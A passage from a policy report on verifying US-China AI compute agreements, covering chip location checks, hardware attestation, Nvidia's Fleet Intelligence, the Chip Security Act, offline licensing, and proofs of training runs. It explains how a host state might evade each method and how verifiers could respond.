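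Location checks are less precise when the servers are far from the chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide. But the nearest ones outside a large, hostile country may be far from its data centres. If a site is 1,200 km from the closest foreign server, a reply takes 12 milliseconds even over a perfect fibre link, and the cautious limit is then 1,800 km. Servers inside the country would shrink the circle, but the host would have to allow them. After a suspension, the host could secretly move such a server along with the chips, and the replies would be as fast as before.

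### If the host has the key

The signature links the timing to a particular chip. Without it, any computer near the server could answer in the chip's place. A host that extracts the chip's private key can copy it to an ordinary computer at the declared site. That computer can then answer every challenge promptly and correctly while the host moves the real chip anywhere.

Because each chip has its own key, a host hiding a 10,000-chip training run would have to extract 10,000 keys, unless it found a flaw that exposed many at once. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* explores a method that recognises a processor by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. The paper describes the method's guarantees as weaker and offers it for hosts that cooperate, so it does not yet solve the problem of a hostile host.

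### Reporting what a chip computes

A chip can take part in an illegal training run without moving, so the verifier also needs reports on how the chip is used. Two security features would make these reports more trustworthy.

Secure boot makes a chip check the maker's signature on its firmware, or basic software, each time it powers up, and blocks any altered version. Confidential computing isolates a program and its data inside the processor, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read them. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that the isolated area can attest to its starting state and the code it runs. A verifier could then confirm, without seeing the data, that a chip had run an agreed program.

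Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, offers confidential computing on its H100 and newer models. But a large training run uses thousands of chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the feature as better suited to limited tasks on single chips until it works reliably across whole clusters. At the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, Nvidia presented a version for complete racks of its Vera Rubin chips and discussed the difficulty of attesting dozens of processors and switches as one system.

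A simple report for the example agreement would be a signed running total of the operations a chip has performed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second at 40 per cent of full speed completes about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. The verifier could add up the totals from every chip to find out how much computing had taken place. If the counter could not go backwards, the total would also include work the chip did offline. But, as with the cooling towers, the verifier could not tell from the total whether the chips had done several permitted runs or one prohibited run.

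To tell these apart, the verifier would need a signed record of each job, with fingerprints of the program, the data, and the weights at the start and end. If the final weights of one job have the same fingerprint as the starting weights of the next, the two jobs belong to the same run. A cheat could break the chain by making a trivial change to the weights between jobs. (Proving a whole training run to a rival takes further methods.)

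| Feature | What it could show | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The chip started with approved firmware | In use |
| Signed identity and configuration | Which chip answered, and whether its firmware is unaltered | In use on Nvidia's newest chips |
| Confidential computing | Which code ran in the isolated area | In use for limited tasks, with larger versions on the way |
| Readings of activity and power | How busy each chip is | In use, but the owner's servers collect them |
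| Signed total of operations | How much work each chip has done | Proposal |
| Signed job records | Which program, data and weights a chip used | Proposal |

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

No government has used these methods to check an arms control agreement. The closest thing to a trial is the American effort to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China.

Nvidia describes its tool, Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for owners to monitor the health of their chips. The owner installs a small program on each server to collect readings of power, temperature and activity. The program also collects signed measurements of each chip's configuration. A server run by Nvidia compares these measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail, either daily or on demand. The signed checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Owners of chips from the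 older Hopper generation, such as the H100, get only the readings.

Nvidia's signatures cover the configuration, but in its description Nvidia doesn't mention a signature on the activity readings, which show how hard the chips have worked. A dishonest owner might therefore be able to change those readings without forging a chip's signature.

TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (December 2025) describes a planned feature that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The tool became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), but Nvidia has not specified how it will verify locations during government audits.

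Owners could at first decline to install the software, as Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In November 2026, however, Nvidia began to require it from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Nvidia's figure, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia has not announced a starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalties either.

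Nobody outside the company has checked the 100,000 figure, which counts the chips the tool covers, not the smuggled chips it has found. There is little other evidence. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers had demonstrated the timing method with H100 chips by September 2025. IAPS worked through a case involving Japan and China using real network delays. Neither exercise tested the method against a government trying to defeat it.

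The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed that bill as of 4 December.

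Accounts differ on what the Act would require. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a passage that requires location verification by "feasible and appropriate" techniques. ZDNet Korea describes the committee's version as light regulation that does not force companies to build in tracking technology. These descriptions can both be accurate if companies can verify location without built-in tracking. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, lists periodic on-site audits as one such method. According to Eastland, the final version would require either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring for exported chips.

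The Act would give American officials information about American chips abroad. China would learn nothing from it about data centres in the United States, so an agreement between the two countries would need a separate, reciprocal arrangement. A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

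### When thousands of chips go quiet

Remote reports avoid only one of the five things that a method may need from the inspected state, the need to admit people, and only until a part breaks. Electricity and a network connection have to keep working, and the landmark servers and the computers that check the signatures must stay online. The keys have to remain secret. The verifier also needs honest operators for readings that the host's own servers collect. Finally, the host has to keep choosing, every day, to leave the chips connected and unaltered.

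Reports could therefore continue during a suspension if the host allowed it, but they would stop once the chips were disconnected. The verifier would still have the last signed reports, but these would go out of date as quickly as an inspector's notes on how the chips were being used.

A verifier can at least easily notice when many chips stop answering. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and about 100 of them are offline on a typical day because of unrelated faults. If all 10,000 stop answering within a minute, there must be a common cause, such as a power cut, a broken cable, a bad software update or an order from the government. The cause may also be a fault in the verifier's own servers, which send the challenges.

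The verifier can use other evidence to narrow down why the chips went silent. If banks and universities in the same city have also gone offline, a damaged cable is more likely. If they are still online and chips at several distant sites went silent at the same moment, somebody probably gave an order. If a thermal satellite shows that a large hall is still hot, the chips probably have power and have lost only their connection. Chips can also be silent because they are in storage. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that delay-based checks offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing, before the chips are installed.

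The verifier can work out the most that the silent chips could compute, but not what they are computing. Ordinary gaps in reporting across a whole country could add up to the 900,000 chip-days that the example run takes. If a million declared chips are each offline 1 per cent of the time, 10,000 chip-days go unreported every day, or 900,000 over 90 days. A cheating state would have to keep changing which chips it used, because the same 10,000 chips could not stay silent for three months without attracting attention.

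A host that had extracted the keys would keep sending false reports, because silence would raise suspicion. If the keys were intact and the checks had a 95 per cent chance of detecting cheating, clean reports would lower the verifier's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, as in the earlier example. But if the verifier thinks there is an even chance that a cheating host has the keys, and that stolen keys would hide everything, clean reports lower its estimate only to about 12 per cent. The longer a suspension lasts, the more time the host has had to work on the chips, so continued clean reports gradually become less reassuring.

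Avellar suggests using remote checks first, then a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. This works well for an exporter whose customers depend on its next delivery. A verifier whose inspectors have just left can still notice an anomaly, but it can't send anyone to investigate.

### Trusting a chip that the rival owns or made

Each side knew who had built a Cold War seismometer and who was hosting it. A Chinese data centre may contain both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and an American verifier has a different reason to doubt the reports from each kind.

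The verifier has some reason to trust the design of an Nvidia chip, but the inspected state has the chip and can try to tamper with it in a laboratory. Researchers with physical access to trusted hardware have broken its protections. The inspected state also has doubts about a rival's product. China's cybersecurity regulator, for example, has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and the company denies that there are any.

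If the chip came from Huawei, the inspected state may not need a laboratory to forge its reports. The factory that installs the private keys could keep copies, and the government could use them to sign any report it liked. China faces the same risk with Nvidia chips in American data centres, particularly if an American company's server decides whether each chip passes the check. The United States faced the same objection over its planned seismic stations.

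AI verification may be able to use something like the separate authentication channels that Simmons devised for those stations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the data that enter and leave a cluster, so the two states don't have to agree on a processor that both trust. The paper doesn't cover undeclared computing, which the verifier would have to look for by other means.

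Chips also become less secure as they age. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that some cryptographic functions are fixed in the hardware, so if someone finds a weakness in them, the owner has to replace the chip. The AI companies' discoveries of December 2026 make this a practical concern. During a suspension, the host would have no reason to replace the chip and might be the first to exploit the weakness.

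### What researchers would have to solve

Baker and colleagues believe that features built into chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than other ways of checking claims about AI. They also identify severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust. Their selected list of research problems for such features has four entries:

- Verifiers need a way to establish which program a chip ran, and where the model and data were, even if the host disguises them. This would have to defeat tricks such as the trivial change to the weights.
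- Engineers need to be able to scan a finished chip and check that its circuits match the published design. Otherwise a factory could add a hidden function that appears in no document.
- Chips need open, thoroughly examined designs for secure boot, confidential computing and protection against tampering, so that experts from both countries can look for flaws.
- The makers of leading AI chips have to adopt those designs.

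Inspectors would have to scan many chips, because a rival could alter only some of them. They could scan a random sample, but the 299 chips that were enough for an inventory would reveal only alterations to 1 per cent or more of the stock. In a stock of a million, almost 10,000 altered chips could go undetected, which is about enough for the example run. The sample would therefore have to be much larger, and inspectors would have to take it while the host still let them in.

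Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for specialists to try to break the proposed systems. Avellar thinks export controls offer a chance to test methods that AI agreements might later need. A commercial programme like Nvidia's could show whether the software runs reliably on hundreds of thousands of chips, but it would test the software against smugglers, who are weaker opponents than a government with its own laboratories and chip factories.

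New designs would also not change the chips that states already own. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may have to be replaced, but a state that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to keep its old ones running.

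## Should AI chips stop working when verification stops?

A host that disconnects its AI chips cuts off the verifier's reports but can still use the chips. Under a proposal called offline licensing, each chip would run for a fixed period or number of operations and then need a new licence, a permission signed by somebody the host does not control. If the host expelled the verifier, the verifier could stop signing licences, and the chips would soon stop working as their current ones ran out.

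RAND researchers proposed offline licensing to stop people from using illegally obtained chips. The licences would come from the chipmaker or a third party such as the US government, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), which opposes the idea. The chip does not need a network connection, because a licence is a small file. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which presents licensing as an international pause button, notes that the file could be delivered on physical media.

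### How a chip runs out of permission

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that some existing chips might be able to receive as a firmware update. Each licence contains the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip then follows four steps:

1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
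2. It checks the regulator's signature, the identity number, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. It records the serial number permanently, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It counts the meter down as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in about eight days.

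An owner could try to load older firmware that lacks the lock, tamper with the meter or steal the regulator's signing key. Petrie concludes from public documents that Nvidia's H100 probably has the security features the design needs, but accepts that physical attacks could still defeat it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) suggests that tamper-evident chips, which show traces of an attack, may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. After a state expels the inspectors, nobody can look for those traces, so the chips would have to resist the attack itself.

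*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger hardware for this purpose, a sealed enclosure holding the AI chip and a second processor that controls everything going in and out. Breaking the seal would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip. Engineers still have to solve several technical problems to build an enclosure that would withstand tampering by a government's laboratories.

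A chip that halts when its licence lapses is fail-closed. A fail-open chip keeps running until it receives an order to stop, but its owner controls what reaches it and could block the order. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider licence expiry the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. But a fail-closed chip can also stop when nobody has cheated, for example because the verifier has lost its signing key or a committee has missed a deadline.

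### Thirty days or six months

Suppose a state has one million declared chips, at the speed assumed at the start of the report, and expels its inspectors. The verifier stops renewing licences the same day. If the verifier has been renewing licences in rotation, some chips stop the next day and the rest follow at a steady rate. If it had renewed every licence on the day of the expulsion, all the chips would run for the full licence term and stop together.

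| | 30-day licences | 180-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| Half the chips have stopped, with renewal in rotation | After 15 days | After 90 days |
| The last chips stop | After 30 days | After 180 days |
| Computing still possible, with renewal in rotation | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Computing still possible, if all were renewed that day | 1 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 × 10^27 FLOP |

Even a 30-day licence would not prevent a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because the whole stock of chips could finish it in under a day. It would do more against a small hidden cluster. With 30-day licences, 10,000 hidden chips could complete at most a third of that run before the licences expired, but with 180-day licences they could complete it twice. Short licences would also help if the agreement limited only runs above 10^27 FLOP, because the whole stock could barely reach that total in 30 days.

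The licence term also sets the deadline for diplomats. Thirty days is not long to settle a dispute serious enough to cause an expulsion, and if licences are renewed in rotation, the economic damage starts on the second day. Six months is more realistic, but both terms would have run out long before the end of the twenty-month interruption in the US-China maritime talks. A verifier could use 30-day licences and grant one-week extensions while talks made progress. This would give the diplomats more time without allowing six months of unverified computing, but the host would have to negotiate under a weekly threat of a shutdown.

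Spare licences would change these figures. Petrie suggests storing several on each chip to avoid needless interruptions, but a host with three unused 30-day licences per chip, plus the one in use, could keep running for up to 120 days. To prevent this, Petrie proposes making chips attest that they have used their old licences before the regulator issues more. If the licence counts operations instead of time, a host can also leave chips idle and save their allowance for after the expulsion.

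### What a state would gain by leaving

Licences reduce the benefit of breaking out of an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two powers that can either keep an agreement or race for dominance at the risk of a catastrophe for both. A simple version shows how licences change the choice. Give the existing balance of power a value of 1, winning the race 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. If the first state to break out has a 75 per cent chance of winning, breaking out is worth

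0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.13,

which is better than staying, unless the risk of catastrophe is above about 11 per cent. Now suppose that expiring licences slow the defector enough to cut its chance of winning to 60 per cent. Breaking out is then worth 0.9, and staying is better even if the race carries no risk of catastrophe.

The verifier also doesn't have to find hidden data centres, which satellites and inspectors can miss. Baker and colleagues point out that a hidden data centre full of locked chips would soon become useless without renewals. This works only if nearly all AI chips have the lock. The verifier would first have to oversee the factories and track down older chips, which requires the same inspections and intelligence as before. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

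Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce. If one side finds out that the other has broken a verification agreement, it can immediately abandon its own restraint. If the chips are locked, a state that has secretly learned to defeat the lock would be racing a rival whose chips are still restricted. It could then shut those chips down completely by refusing to sign the rival's renewals. The 60 per cent in the example therefore applies only if nobody has broken the lock, and a state planning to leave the agreement would have tried to break the lock beforehand.

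### Depending on a rival's signature

Few governments would let hospitals, banks and factories depend on permission from an enemy. The state that renews the chips' licences could demand trade concessions or territory in return, and it could carry out its threat without using force or even breaking the agreement. In a crisis, the host might also interpret a mass shutdown as the start of a war, especially if its armed forces used the same chips. Setting the date in advance would make the shutdown less surprising, but it would still do as much damage.

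One reply is to split the power to sign licences among several governments. If n governments hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, then n − k + 1 of them must refuse to block it. This doesn't help with only two governments, because if both must sign, each can veto the other's chips, and if one signature is enough, each can license its own. If the United States, China and three other countries hold keys, and three signatures are enough, the United States could stop Chinese chips only if two of the other three countries also refused to sign. This protects China from American coercion, but it also means that China's chips would keep working after a real violation unless two of those three countries refused to sign.

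Such keyholders might be hard to find, because they would need to know whether the host was complying. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) doubts that all parties would trust any existing body with that much knowledge of their AI programmes. Aarne and Petrie also expect major powers to insist on vetoes over new rules for the chips, because a majority could otherwise write rules aimed at one country. They suggest that a new rule should need approval from every major power, but that extending an existing rule should need approval from fewer of them, so that a deadlock would not halt the chips.

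Expired chips could also slow down instead of stopping, an option included in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). This would do less economic damage, but it is weak protection if a state has a large stock of chips. At 10 per cent of normal speed, a million chips could still finish the 3 × 10^25 FLOP run in about nine days. At 1 per cent they would need about three months, and most civilian services would have failed by then.

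Limiting what the chips may do would be less crude than shutting them off. Petrie and colleagues describe baseline rules that would apply after a licence expired. Chips in small clusters with slow links to the outside could run anything, while larger clusters could run only programs the authorities had already signed as safe, such as a hospital's existing model. The host could then keep its existing services but lose the ability to train large models. However, engineers could not reliably correct a mistake in the baseline rules later, and a model that looked safe when the authorities signed it might turn out to be dangerous.

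Another protection is to make each side's chips need the other's signature to run. Washington then couldn't stop Chinese chips without expecting Beijing to stop American ones. The threat of retaliation works best when both sides would lose about as much. A country that relied more heavily on AI would be easier to coerce, and one that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips would have little to fear.

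A state could also avoid the external signature by binding itself. In another proposal from Petrie and colleagues, an owner irrevocably commits its chips to a rule for a fixed term, and the chips can prove this to others. When the term ends, the restriction lapses and the chips keep working. If a state made a 180-day commitment and renewed it every 90 days, a missed renewal would give its rival 90 days' warning. Nobody could use this arrangement to shut down another country's chips. It is harder to build, though, because the chips would have to recognise a prohibited training run by themselves.

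None of these replies removes the incentive to make chips without locks. A government that expects coercion will spend more on its own factories. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that even the milder Chip Security Act could erode trust in American chips, although the draft it examined avoided mandatory kill switches. CAIS Action Fund likewise stresses that location checks could not disable a chip. Aarne and Petrie answer that no country yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that governments could keep production divided. Leaving the agreement would then take years, which would give others time to react. But a country that feared relying on its rival's signature would have good reason to reject divided production too.

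### If the dispute becomes a war

Splitting the keys would still help in open conflict if enough neutral governments kept signing licences. They could do this even if cables were cut, because somebody could carry the licences across a border, but both sides would put heavy pressure on them. Mutual dependence would probably fail, because once each side has stopped signing, neither has anything left to threaten the other with. A government that saw war coming would also have stored licences or moved its military work to unlocked chips. Petrie and colleagues say it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody could swap out the controlled chips in military systems during a conflict.

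Reduced speed and the baseline rules would last longest, because they are stored in the chips and need no further signatures. They would let the host keep hospitals and other approved services running, but would benefit the verifier only while the enclosures stayed intact. A government at war would have a strong reason to break the enclosures open, and nobody would be on site to stop it. Expiring licences therefore suit the first months of a suspension better than a war.

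### Why RAND's authors are cautious

Gabriel Kulp, who helped develop offline licensing at RAND, also co-wrote the report by Baker and colleagues, which urges caution about verification tools that can also enforce an agreement. Such tools could prevent violations, but a rival could also use them as a weapon. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

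Enforcement also makes the equipment harder to trust. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping many monitoring devices off the internet, partly so that the verifier can't easily sabotage them all at once by sending a message. A device that only records can stay isolated, but one that needs regular permission from outside must accept messages from the state the host fears, even if they arrive on a memory stick. The host might then refuse to install the monitoring equipment at all, and the verifier would lose both the evidence and the ability to shut down the chips.

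The report sketches a compromise that would give the verifier "visibility but not veto power". A small, known group of the host's own chips would approve all its licences, while the verifier monitored every message to and from them. An undeclared data centre would still need licences, so the verifier would see its requests but could not refuse them. The host would keep spare approving chips in highly secure places, in case somebody sabotaged the first group. If the host cut off the monitoring, its data centres would keep running. The verifier would no longer see new licences, but it would know how many chips had held one up to that day.

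## Can a training run be proved to a rival at a distance?

Training a model is a long series of calculations, and anyone with the same starting weights, code and data can repeat part of the series and check the result. A state could use this to prove a declared run to a rival without admitting inspectors while the run takes place. Repeating the whole series would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier would check only a random sample.

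### Repeating part of a run

The method has five steps:

1. Before the run, the developer publishes fingerprints of the training code and of the data, including the order in which the model will see them.
2. During the run, the developer divides the work into short segments and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the training program's working values, after each one. It regularly publishes one fingerprint that covers all the new checkpoints.
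3. Once the developer can no longer change the records, the verifier picks segments at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the checkpoint from the start of a chosen segment, confirms its fingerprint and repeats the calculations.
5. The computer compares its result with the checkpoint from the end of the segment.

To produce the single fingerprint in step 2, the developer fingerprints each checkpoint, then fingerprints the results in pairs until one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that one checkpoint out of 10,000 belongs to the tree, the developer only has to reveal 14 other fingerprints, which total less than half a kilobyte.

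*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance of finding a false segment with the same formula as for missing chips in a register: 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the share of false segments and k the number of checks. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 100 checks have about a 63 per cent chance of finding one, and 300 checks about a 95 per cent chance. If only 0.1 per cent are false, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance, and the verifier would need about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent.

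The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments, however large the run is. Suppose the developer divides a 90-day run on 10,000 chips into 10,000 segments. Each segment is about 13 minutes' work for the whole cluster, so repeating 300 of them takes 3 per cent of the original computing. A trusted computer with 1,000 similar chips could do it in 27 days. Segments a tenth as long would cut the time to less than three days, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. If a model has 500 billion weights and each takes 12 bytes, one checkpoint takes up 6 terabytes and 10,000 checkpoints take up 60,000 terabytes.

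The verifier must not reveal which segments it will check until the developer has committed to its records. Nguyen and colleagues therefore draw the segments using a random number that doesn't exist until then, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a public blockchain. If the verifier instead announced its checks during the run, with the total fixed at 300, the developer could safely falsify its remaining records after the 300th check.

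### From ownership disputes to arms control

The method began as a way to settle who had trained a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) counts a false proof as a successful forgery only if it takes less computing than honest training. This makes sense if the cheat is a company that has stolen a model and wants to save money, but a government hiding a prohibited run might be willing to use more computing on the forgery than on the run itself.

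Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for governments in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Under his scheme, AI chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep a transcript of every run. Inspectors would examine random chips and ask for the transcript that explained each snapshot. A snapshot without a transcript would expose an undeclared run. But inspectors need access to the chips, so this part of the scheme would end if the state expelled them.

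A developer can also fake a transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two known tricks. The developer can start the declared run from weights already close to the finished model, or invent training data that push the weights in a chosen direction. The second trick is particularly dangerous because the trusted computer would reproduce the segment perfectly. A state could secretly train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, then declare a short, legal run whose invented data led to the same weights.

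To block both tricks, Choi and colleagues make the developer commit in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The protection would be stronger if the seed came from an outside source after the developer had committed to its data, because the developer could not then design the data to suit the order.

They also found a test that needs little computing, so a verifier can apply it to every segment. A model partly memorises the examples it has just seen, so it does unusually well on them at the next checkpoint, but the effect soon fades. By testing a few examples from each segment, the verifier can estimate whether the developer used the declared data at the declared time. In experiments with small language models, the methods caught all the published attacks on proof-of-learning and needed as little as 1.3 per cent of the original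 computing. For the example run, that is about 28 hours on all 10,000 chips.

Choi and colleagues do not claim that their tests are provably secure, and they accept that the verifier would almost certainly miss changes to a few data points. Their verifier also sees the training data and the weights, and they leave keeping these confidential to future work. Two rivals therefore could not use the method as it stands.

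Nguyen and colleagues compared repetition with a less demanding check, which looks for anomalies in statistics the developer records at each step. That check detected crude tampering, but only repetition detected fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics. Repetition took less than 1.5 seconds for each submission, but the models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, about a million times fewer than in the storage example. The system also wrongly rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs, or about two in every 50. The two governments could settle such cases with further checks while they were still cooperating, but after a suspension the accusations might remain unresolved for years.

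### When honest machines disagree

One reason an honest run might be wrongly rejected is that two computers can do the same calculation correctly and get different results. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round the rest away, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, and then 1, gives 1. But if the computer first adds 1 to −65,504, it rounds the result back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

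Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them at different points. Badash and colleagues gave two Nvidia chips a short calculation whose exact answer is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0. Over a long training run, such differences can build up until two computers doing the same training produce noticeably different models.

One solution is to accept small differences. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the declared final weights and those produced by repeating the segment, then divide it by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. The segment passes if the result is below an agreed limit. Lowering the limit leaves a cheat less room for small, deliberate changes but rejects more honest work. Developers could instead switch off the chip features that cause the differences, but this often slows training considerably.

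Badash and colleagues tested how three generations of Nvidia chips add and round, then wrote software that imitates them on an ordinary processor. The software exactly reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training. The verifier only needs to know which type of chip did the original work. Exact results would let the two sides compare fingerprints without arguing about how large a difference to allow. They could also repeat a segment of the training run on processors from both countries, so that neither side's manufacturer could falsify the answer alone.

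But ordinary processors are much slower than AI chips, so this would suit only small samples. Engineers would also have to fix the order in which the training software carries out operations, and study Huawei's chips in the same way as Nvidia's.

### Proofs that keep the run secret

A zero-knowledge proof could let the developer convince a rival that it had carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. Nobody would have to repeat the calculation, so the two sides would not need a trusted computer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how current systems do this.

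The developer first rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers, commits to every intermediate value, and then answers random challenges. Many of the claims it must prove involve very long sums, such as those in a matrix multiplication. A procedure called sumcheck checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so about a billion terms take 30 rounds. In each round the developer answers with a simple polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose a false answer. Checking the finished proof takes between milliseconds and seconds.

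Producing the proof takes far longer. AI chips are fast because they work with short, rounded numbers, but the proof needs exact arithmetic, often with much longer numbers, and has to cover every intermediate value. To prove one step of fine-tuning (further training) of an existing model with 7 billion parameters, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives performance figures for early systems on small networks, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for larger networks. The times are not directly comparable because the hardware and security levels differ.

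| Proof of | Model | Time to produce | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step | 10 million parameters | Under a second | *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* |
| One training step | VGG-11, an image model | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| Main operations in one test of a finished model | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

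The fine-tuning proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step it proves. At the same ratio, proving the whole example run would occupy 10 million chips, about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, for 90 days. The proof would probably need even more computation, because this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model, while full training changes every weight. Liang and colleagues call proofs of full training "prohibitively expensive" for models of this type.

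Newer systems are faster. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds to prove each training step, again with a small add-on. A laptop can check a combined proof of 10,000 steps in about 0.13 seconds, but producing the 10,000 separate proofs one after another would take two to four days.

Sampling could also reduce the computing needed. If the example run had a million steps and the developer proved 300 of them, chosen at random, the proofs would take about 30 per cent as much computing as the run, assuming that proving a step still takes 1,000 times as much computing as running it. That would be expensive but conceivable for two governments that could not agree on a trusted computer. The estimate is only a projection from fine-tuning, and the developer would have to reproduce the chosen steps exactly.

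Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove a training run by proving something about the finished model instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model performs on it. This could support an agreement that limits what models can do, but it does not show how many operations the training used.

Even if a valid proof of training took little compute to produce, it would not reveal runs that the state never declared. It also wouldn't show where the work took place, so a state could present one run as the work of two data centres and use the second for something else.

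### Accounting for every chip

To look for undeclared runs at a known site, the verifier has to show that the declared work used up the available computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The site keeps a register of its jobs, the verifier checks a sample of them, and then calculates

unexplained chip-days = (chips × days) − verified chip-days − idle chip-days.

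The example run takes 900,000 chip-days, so it can be ruled out at a site only if fewer chip-days than that are unaccounted for. Ruling out a run spread over several sites requires a combined account of their chip-days.

Power sensors inside the site can test the claim that chips were idle. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 10,000 working chips draw 13 megawatts. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is 10 per cent of the full-load draw, which a good meter should detect easily. If the host spread the same work over a year, it would need only about 2,500 chips at a time, and their draw would be 2.5 per cent of full load.

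Power meters are less useful if the host claims the chips were doing permitted work, since different kinds of work can draw the same power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that temporary access to the site's code could help, because it would give analysts example power readings for each kind of job.

Better evidence can come from network taps, devices that record or fingerprint the data passing through the cables between chips. Chips that train one model together have to exchange large updates constantly. When the trusted computer repeats a declared segment, it can recreate this traffic and compare it with the tap's record. This comparison also makes it harder to count one run twice, since each site's tap would need a record of matching traffic at the declared time. Baker and colleagues expect that engineers could add some taps to existing chips,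 though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

A host could still cheat by understating its efficiency. If its chips reached 40 per cent of their top speed and it declared 39 per cent, the resulting 2.5 per cent error could conceal the example run at a site with 100,000 chips. The records of the declared jobs could all be genuine, and the power readings might look plausible. The verifier would need to know how fast each job could have run on that equipment, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

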